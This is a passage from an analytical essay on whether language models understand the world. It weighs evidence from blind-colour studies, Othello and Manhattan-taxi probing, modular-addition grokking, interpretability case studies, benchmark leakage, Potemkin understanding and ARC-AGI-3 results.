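In a later study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but that the two groups reasoned about colour similarly. Both expected two bananas to be the same colour. They expected the same of two stop signs, whose colour has a purpose, but not of two cars. They also made similar judgements about imaginary objects and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had apparently learned more from language about how colour works than about which objects have which colours.

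On a model-based or ability-based account, the blind participants really do understand colour, although they don't know what seeing red is like. Their understanding wouldn't count if understanding colour required the experience of seeing it. So a sceptic who says that a language model can't understand colour because it has never seen any has to say why the blind participants' explanations don't show understanding.

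One possible explanation is that blind people lack only sight, while a text-only model has no senses at all. A blind person can feel the heat of the sun, pick up a banana and ask someone about it. She can also learn from touch and hearing what it means to perceive something, and apply that idea to sight. Harnad would say that her indirect knowledge of colour rests on this direct grounding. The studies therefore show that a person can understand something without perceiving it, but not that a system could understand everything that way.

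In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child has to say what that person thinks is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag in the story transparent, and the language model GPT-3.5 often failed to take into account that the person could see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work in which many such mistakes disappeared once the story spelled out what transparency implied. They connect the mistakes with models never having seen a transparent bag. But someone born blind has never seen one either, and could easily know that sighted people can see into it, so lack of sight can't be the whole explanation. The model may have failed to use information in its training text.

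### Whether text and image models converge

Text and photographs record the same world in different ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, as models improve, those trained on different kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. If the hypothesis is true, it supports the view, which Søgaard partly accepts, that a model's words can refer to things because its representations are organised like those things.

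Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent the same things as similar. They gave about a thousand pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours inside each model and measured how far the two lists overlapped. For example, if a picture of a lighthouse is close to pictures of harbours and cliffs in the vision model, its caption should be close to the captions of those pictures in the language model. By chance, the lists would overlap by about 1%. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 16%. Huh and colleagues acknowledged they didn't know whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

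A more direct test resembles Bender and Koller's example of the dogs. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to match images to words without any examples of which belonged together, using only the distances among the images and among the words. If "cat" is close to "dog" and far from "lorry", and three groups of pictures show the same pattern, that pattern helps identify the lorries. Telling the cats from the dogs requires comparisons with other categories. The method did better than chance on small sets of categories. This modest success counts against the claim that unpaired text and pictures contain no information about how they correspond.

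Recent work has weakened the broader hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of neighbours with far more data and found that the overlap fell substantially as the collection grew to millions of items. In a set of a thousand pictures, a spaniel's nearest neighbour may be any other dog, but among millions it is likely to be another spaniel in a similar pose, and captions often leave out such details. The paper concludes that the models mainly share broad categories. It also finds that newer language models don't continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

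*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies another problem. Some measures of similarity rise as networks get larger, even if the networks have nothing in common. After correcting for this, the paper finds little evidence that the overall arrangement of items in different models converges. Text and image models still tend to place the same items near each other, though not at the same distances. So text seems to capture some of the structure that pictures capture, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that a good enough language model would learn everything a vision model learns.

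### Relations all the way down

The blogger Scott Alexander's dialogue *Meaningful* makes fun of the complaint that matching structures misses the point because a text model knows only how words are related and never reaches the things themselves. Two children read an AI's sentence about boys who splash each other with water. One says that the AI understands water, and the other objects that it knows only which words go together and has no idea what water looks like or how it feels to be wet. Two chemists overhear them, and one remarks that the children don't understand water either, because they know only how certain sights, tastes and feelings go together and have never heard of H₂O. The chemists then admit that there are probably levels below chemistry that they know nothing about. Two angels look down on the chemists in the same way, and God, at the top, sees a pretty pattern in a cellular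 automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules.

In a comment below the dialogue, Alexander says he doesn't believe in grounding one system of symbols in another that is the "Real Thing". In his view, language, sensation and chemistry are each consistent bodies of knowledge that partly match one another, and someone who knows one of them has little basis for telling someone who knows another that she is just shuffling symbols. One reader replied that the child at least knows that the word "water" *describes* something, whereas GPT-2 would treat a book about addition as text to imitate, not as instructions. Later models do follow written instructions, so that test no longer separates them from people, but it is still unclear whether they do so because they understand what the words are about.

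The dialogue is effective against anyone who thinks understanding a thing requires knowing what it ultimately is, since by that standard nobody understood water before modern chemistry. It is less effective against premise 5. The child's sensations don't just match the chemistry of water but are caused by water, which is why she can think about it without having heard of H₂O. A text-only model is also causally connected to water, but through people who saw it and wrote about it. If what the model has read about water is wrong, it can only compare texts, whereas the child can check for herself with water from a tap.

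## Whether models hold a coherent picture of the world inside

Text may contain a lot of information about the world, but we can't infer from this what a particular network has learned. Two neural networks, like LOOK-UP and EQUATION, can produce the same answer in different ways. This difference matters on the model-based account of understanding, and researchers have to look inside a network to find it.

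### A network that tracks a board

The best-known attempt uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change the colour of many discs, so knowing who placed a disc isn't enough to tell you its current colour.

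Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that it still predicted legal moves when the researchers withheld from training every game with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games.

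Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the state of the board. They fed it the moves of a game and recorded the activity at one layer, which is a list of 512 numbers. They repeated this for many games and labelled each list with the true state of one square (empty, black or white). Then they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers, and tested it on games it hadn't seen. If the probe predicts accurately on those games, the network's activity contains information about the square.

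The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the list $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above zero:

$$w \cdot x + b > 0,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Linear probes for "black" and "white" made many mistakes. More complex probes, which were small neural networks themselves, had error rates as low as 1.7%. But a complex probe might do much of the work itself. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with a climate model in which a clever enough classifier could find jet streams, although no variable in the model stands for one.

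The researchers therefore also changed the network's activity so that it encoded a different disc on a chosen square, and let the network continue from there. In one position, black can play C7 only because this traps the white disc on D6. If the network relies on its record of D6, changing that record should make it less likely to predict C7, and it did. Other edits led the network to predict moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. So the network was using the information the probes had found.

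### What later work changed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler version of the same record. The network had to predict moves for both players, so they guessed it might label discs "mine" and "yours". A black disc would then be "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, which would explain why linear probes for "black" had failed. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" recovered the board almost perfectly. This makes it much less likely that the probes were computing the board themselves.

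Larger networks seem to learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game. The models learned very similar features and reached up to 99% accuracy on a measure of how well they had picked up the board's layout.

Other findings are less favourable. The original network seemed to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspected that simpler rules were enough by then because few squares were left. The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained one network on computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on championship games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, later checked whether each network treated different openings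 as equivalent when they led to the same position. The network trained on random games mostly did, while the other mostly did not. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on the championship network, it immediately started making illegal ones.

Beckmann and Queloz are more positive about the championship network. Its predictions depended on squares all over the board, including some that had nothing to do with whether a move was legal. They compare this to an expert's sense of the whole position. That could be right, since experts choose moves for strategic reasons. But the same pattern could also arise if the network had learned irrelevant associations, and its failure after unexpected moves makes this explanation hard to dismiss.

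The experiment with the successful network supports the structural claim that training on sequences alone can produce an internal record of a hidden situation, and that the network uses this record. But even this result doesn't show that a model's states refer to anything, because the training games came from a computer program and there was no physical board for the record to be about.

### Manhattan with impossible streets

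Vafa and colleagues doubt that the usual tests can detect a coherent world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network has a world model.

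In the main experiment, three networks learned from street directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The routes were generated between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example named the start and the destination, then listed the turns as compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes that imitated the effect of traffic, and the third from 91 million routes that wandered at random.

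All three networks nearly always chose a legal next turn. Probes could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activity in more than 90% of cases. Vafa and colleagues then added a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The researchers scored how consistently each network did this from 0 to 1. They also tested how the networks handled detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones.

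| Training routes | Same corner, same continuations | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that the third network's routes implied. They asked it for routes between 6,400 pairs of places and had a program add streets to a blank map wherever the routes needed them. The program used real streets for as long as it could, but the map still included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

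### An accurate map that the network misreads

This is weaker evidence against an accurate map inside the network than it seems, because the researchers drew their map from the network's routes. Like a driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about where she is, the network could have taken impossible turns despite having an accurate map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this is what happened to the network trained on random routes. They looked for a pattern of activity for each intersection and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used these patterns, they took a taxi that was one turn from its destination and changed its encoded position to another corner, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would have been right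 from the new corner. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they used the pattern for a random intersection instead.

The network had learned the streets as well. For 77% of streets, when the researchers activated the pattern for an intersection and fed in a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. Without this signal, it still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant places.

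Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way the network stores positions. It packs more than 4,500 intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns that represent them overlap. This usually does little harm because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so when the network confuses two of them, the turn it picks is often still legal. But on long trips, the signal for the taxi's true position can become weak enough for noise to activate the wrong intersection. In training, trips typically began about 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of those longer trips.

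If this diagnosis is right, strengthening the signal for the correct position should help. Doing so raised the share of trips without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. Among trips with frequent detours, the share that succeeded rose from 63% to 72%. This supports the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, even though researchers gave the network its correct position after every move.

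Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections to the same standard in the network trained on the shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes, so Vafa and colleagues' pessimism about those two seems right. They are also right that none of the three networks would be a reliable guide to Manhattan. But they were wrong to infer that the third had a bad map because it gave bad directions. On a model-based account, it has learned the layout of the streets but can't always apply what it has learned.

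### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict something well without having found the deeper explanation. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately. They then briefly trained it to predict the force on a planet. If the network had learned something equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, this should have been easy, and one formula should have fitted its answers. But the formulas that fitted best looked nothing like Newton's, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

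This is good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had no model of orbits, because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. The network may have learned something closer to Kepler's laws, which would be a real but shallower understanding. The experiment also tests what a network learns from a little extra training, which might not draw on all its useful knowledge.

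### Concepts, facts and principles

These cases suggest that a network may have some kinds of understanding and lack others. Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of understanding, based on the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected.

The first tier is *conceptual understanding*, which connects different appearances of the same thing through an internal pattern that researchers call a feature. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", text about it in several languages, and pictures of it. Other bridges might activate the feature weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge did so strongly. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical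 form, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes. Whether it *refers* to the bridge depends on which theory of reference one accepts, and editing the feature cannot settle that question.

A model with *state-of-the-world understanding* connects features to form facts. It might link its feature for Michael Jordan to its feature for basketball. Links like this are fixed during training, but a model can also track a changing situation, as the Othello network does.

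The third tier is *principled understanding*, in which one rule replaces many separate facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, where the count starts again after a fixed number. On a clock, for example, 9 plus 5 is 2. The network's numbers ran from 0 to 112, so 55 plus 71 made 13. The network was given many sums with their answers but was not told the rule.

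At first the network memorised the examples, getting every sum in its training set right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. In these experiments it happened only when the training penalised large weights, because storing every answer separately increased that penalty.

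Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The sum of 55 and 71 goes once round the circle and stops at 13, so the network needs no separate step for starting again at zero. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

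Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and each $k$ stands for a circle on which the angles turn $k$ times as fast. The right answer scores 1 on every circle.

One circle would work in theory, but it wouldn't clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For $k=1$, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. For $k=28$, 14 scores only 0.01, but 17 scores 0.998. A third circle with $k=14$ would rule out 17, which scores about −1 there. The network used five circles, and their combined scores picked out the right answer.

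The researchers confirmed this by switching off the circles to test how well the network did from memory, and by keeping only the circles to test how well they did alone. The network at first relied on memorised answers, like LOOK-UP. While it was still doing so, it gradually formed a general method, more like EQUATION, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply as the memorised answers faded.

This is the clearest of these examples of a network finding a principle by itself, but it is also a very small one. The network had one layer and dealt only with a table of sums that people had chosen. Its success shows that training can produce a general method, but not that it usually does, or that a network could find the principles behind something as messy as a disease.

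### Inside larger models

Some evidence suggests that general-purpose models have similar mechanisms. In their later essay, Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study which found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month that comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to use a separate circle of twelve positions for months. This is evidence of a general method, though only for addition.

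Another study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a medical case. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which is sensible because her symptoms point to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The researchers tested whether the model reached this answer through a diagnosis or only from words that often occur together in medical texts. They traced which features activated which others, and found that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. So the model used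 an internal diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

The study covers one prompt, and the method gives only an approximate picture of the network, leaving out parts that can't be interpreted. The result doesn't show that the model would diagnose other cases in the same way, or that its links between diseases and symptoms are generally correct. Both models are also far smaller and older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Larger models have more room for both general methods and memorised answers, so we can't assume they work in the same way.

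### When a probe finds what the network doesn't use

Probes can also be misleading, because a network may carry information that it doesn't use. The coordinates in the taxi study may be an example. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of an intersection very accurately from its pattern, and they could still do so, though much less accurately, with an untrained network of the same design. They didn't show that the trained network uses the coordinates. Their evidence that it uses an internal map comes from the edits that moved the taxi.

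Researchers can address this problem with interventions, but a successful edit shows only that the network uses that information in that situation. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a 2026 study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone, and kept finding different sets with little overlap. A researcher who has found one good mechanism therefore can't assume that the network always uses it, or that a bad mechanism is responsible whenever the good one is inactive.

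### Rules of thumb

Another criticism is that what looks like a world model may be a large collection of local rules. A 2024 study of the Othello network found many such rules, including one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons respond to how far the game has progressed and make moves at the edge of the board more likely towards the end.

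The rule about A4 could be part of *how* the network keeps its record of the board. A street map also consists of local facts, such as that going north from one corner leads to another. It is still a map, provided those facts fit together well enough to handle routes that nobody has tried. The rule about the edge of the board, by contrast, makes a move more likely whether or not the move is legal.

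Local rules can also be more accurate together than separately. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the answer at about 92, and another computes the last digit, 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. Queloz and Beckmann argue against dismissing the result as a trick just because each part is a rule of thumb.

But these mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Some language models contain a mechanism that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms respond to the content. In another experiment, GPT-2 learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but it relied partly on actors' names, and replacing a name often reversed its classification.

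Human knowledge is patchy too. Many people are surprised to learn that Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles. They know that Nevada is east of California, and they picture the map by that rule rather than by the shape of the coast. We still credit them with some understanding of American geography. A sceptic who says that understanding requires a perfectly coherent model of the world must therefore deny that people understand most things.

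Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but think there is an important difference, which is that people can notice when a shortcut has failed, override it and look for a few principles that explain many cases. Someone who looks up Reno on a map can correct her mistake about where it is and ask what else she has got wrong. They find only scattered signs of this control in language models. If they are right, having shortcuts is less of a weakness in these models than lacking a reliable way to select when to use them.

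### Whether a world model would be enough

Gupta and Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* (2025) that even a perfect world model may not be enough for understanding. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. Someone enters a number by adding that many dominoes to the start of the chain. The falling dominoes test whether the number has any divisors other than 1 and itself, and one stretch falls only if they find one. Suppose the number is 641 and this stretch never falls. With a model that tracks each domino, we can explain this by pointing out that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either. But the best explanation is that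 641 is prime, and no list of standing and fallen dominoes includes that fact.

Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check every step of a proof and still not understand why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi think a model that tracks only the steps could likewise confirm that each one follows from those before it, but could not pick out the crucial idea or explain why anyone would try it.

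Their third example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can jump between certain fixed orbits. Bohr proposed this because atoms give off light only at particular frequencies, which earlier physics couldn't explain. According to the philosopher Karl Popper, someone who can picture the orbits but doesn't know about this problem doesn't understand the theory as a solution to it. That seems right about understanding a theory, but the sceptical argument is about understanding reality, and a person could understand a good deal about atoms without knowing why Bohr proposed his model.

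One could reply to the first example that a world model could represent primality in addition to dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a model's states can include any abstraction we like, no failure of understanding could count against the idea that a world model is enough for understanding, because we could always add another state. A reviewer of their paper found this circular, because Gupta and Pruthi first define world models narrowly and then fault them for what the definition leaves out. The reviewer also asked why letting a model represent primality would make the idea untestable.

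The reviewer has a good point, since researchers can test whether a network represents an abstraction. Suppose a network predicts which dominoes will fall. Researchers could look for a feature that is active for prime numbers, change it, and see whether the network then predicts that a different stretch will fall. Researchers have already identified a general principle in the modular addition network and checked that the network depends on it, so they don't have to attribute the principle to the model by definition.

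Gupta and Pruthi's examples still count against the common inference that a network understands what it tracks. Evidence that it tracks the pieces on a board, or the corner where a taxi is, doesn't show that it grasps why they behave as they do. A defender of the model-based account can accept this and require a model that also captures the relevant explanation. A successful probe for positions or states would then no longer be enough, and researchers would have to say in advance which explanation they are looking for.

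## What tests of behaviour show about reasoning and acting systems

Researchers have mostly traced world models in small networks, or in language models well behind the strongest ones. Most of the evidence about the systems people use in late 2026 comes from their performance. Whether performance is part of understanding or only evidence of it, we learn little from a test that a system can pass by recalling the answers. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that a person can get perfect exam scores and still lack understanding. Judging that someone understands a subject is also a better guide to how she is likely to do in future than a record of her past performance.

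### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Nobody could build Block's lookup table, but a benchmark may have only a few hundred questions, and a large model can memorise that many answers. If the solutions are on the web, they may end up in the model's training text.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. Each problem describes a fault, and the system has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems the audit examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, and the research institute Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

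Memorised solutions raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but a faulty test can also reward memorisation. If a test accepts only the fix that the original programmers wrote, a model that remembers this fix will pass, while one that works out a different, equally good fix will fail. A program like LOOK-UP would then score higher than one like EQUATION. Unsolved problems don't have this weakness, which is one reason AI results on open research questions are of interest.

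A less obvious form of leakage affects the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how efficiently systems learn something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Official scores come from private tasks, so models can't simply memorise the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, describes how developers can get round this by having a model invent and solve similar tasks, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, few of the private ones would be very different from those the model had practised.

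The foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. Part of its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't name the test or say which colours the numbers stood for, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests that its training included ARC data, but doesn't show how much. The model may also have done more than memorise, just as a student who has solved thousands of algebra problems may understand algebra very well. But her mark is weaker evidence of how she would cope with a kind of mathematics she had never met, and Chollet's test was supposed to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems.

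### Defining a concept and using it

Even if none of its questions have leaked into the training data, a test designed for people may not work for models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake when writing one. An examiner can therefore find the mistake with very few questions.

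An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

So a person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must understand the concept. This doesn't follow for a language model, because its interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$ and could agree with $f^*$ on all of $S$ but differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce rhyming words when it had to use the scheme, and then seemed to recognise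 that its words didn't rhyme.

To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined, by asking them to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it fitted the concept or no longer did.

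| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Producing examples | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing examples | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The paper reports classification errors at twice these rates, so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, counts as 100%.

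These error rates are high, but the study didn't give people the same tasks, so we can't tell how unusual the pattern is. Students, too, memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by requiring models to classify several examples correctly, as well as give the definition, to pass the keystone. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on the later tasks. Some tasks also need skills besides a grasp of the concept. Rhymes and syllables, for instance, are harder for language models because they process tokens rather than sounds. This can't explain all the errors, because the models also made mistakes in game theory and psychology.

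In a second test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. Reasoning therefore seems to help with consistency, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks.

### The same gap in newer models

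All of those models are now old. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the method for five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They didn't repeat the original study, because they replaced its concepts with the rules of 400 public ARC tasks. Besides the usual task of producing the right grid, each model had to do five things in separate conversations:

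- write a program that carries out the rule;
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work back from a second grid to a possible first one.

The three models named above produced the right grid for 84–89% of the tasks, but they passed all five of the other tests on only 21–58% of the tasks, depending on the model. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time.

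Beger and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison, using 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Testing the model once in each of the five ways exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for testing it five times in the same way. Without the test that required inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. GPT-5.4's main weakness on these tasks seems to be general unreliability, and there is little sign that it has special difficulty using a rule in a new way.

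The programs that GPT-5.4 wrote for these tasks were much more reliable than its direct answers. Running the programs on up to 10,000 further grids never changed whether one passed. Yet when the model answered directly, it failed at least one of ten further rounds of testing on 15 of the 20 tasks. It can apparently write down a rule as general as EQUATION's and then not follow it when it answers directly. When any of the five models had written a correct program, 79% of its wrong answers on the other tests contradicted that program. A wrong answer must contradict any program that handles the case correctly, so this figure is less striking than it looks, but it does show that most of these mistakes didn't come from having the wrong rule. The taxi network with an accurate map of Manhattan had a similar problem.

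The models did much worse on 50 new tasks that Beger and colleagues made. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of these tasks, and the models wrote correct programs for only 6–25%. Exposure to the public tasks in training may explain part of the difference, though the new tasks may also be harder. The researchers kept a new task if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, but they didn't measure how often people would pass all five tests. They also ran most of the models at a low reasoning setting. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) found a similar inconsistency in reasoning models whose weights are public. The best of these scored 63.48%, and the models often failed to apply an inferred rule to every test grid. They did well with ideas such as "above and below" and worse when they had to compare objects.

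### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. The games contain no words or numbers, and their designers tried to make them unlike existing video games. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bounce off one another. Random play almost never completes a level after the first.

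The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level, not that everyone can win them all. A system's score for a level depends on the number of actions it takes, $a$, compared with a typical successful human player's number, $h$:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system scores 25% if it needs twice as many actions as the human player, and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human player. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a system solved 30% of the games.

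| Month in 2026 | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model's own replies carried forward | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in one set of runs on the second harness Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded, but these results contradict that.

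A lookup table could not have done this on games its makers had never seen. It could on the 25 public games, where a program released by the foundation scores 100% by replaying people's moves. Official scores therefore come only from private games, which are deliberately different from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't easily check for this. Such training might make the private games more familiar, but it wouldn't give the model the rules of any particular one.

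Astra's notes also suggest that it wasn't relying on trial and error. It invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. On the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, so its later moves depend on them. In a separate setup that let Astra run code, it wrote programs to find its way through a maze with guards, to handle combat and moving patrols, and to compare its predictions with what happened. Beckmann and Queloz had found only scattered signs that language models can notice and correct errors in this way. On a model-based account, this is fairly direct evidence of a world model, though part of that model is in files outside the network. A stronger test would be to change Astra's notes and see whether its moves change accordingly, but nobody has reported doing this.

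### Whether the model or the harness earns the credit

The two September scores come from the same model run in different harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes most of Astra's score to the harness. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score of 62.7% on the standard harness. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

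TNW is right about the comparison, but better memory can't explain Astra's result by itself. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol got similar help: its reasoning was retained and its long conversations were compressed. Its scores tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. But tripling a score near 7.8% would still leave it far below 99.9%.

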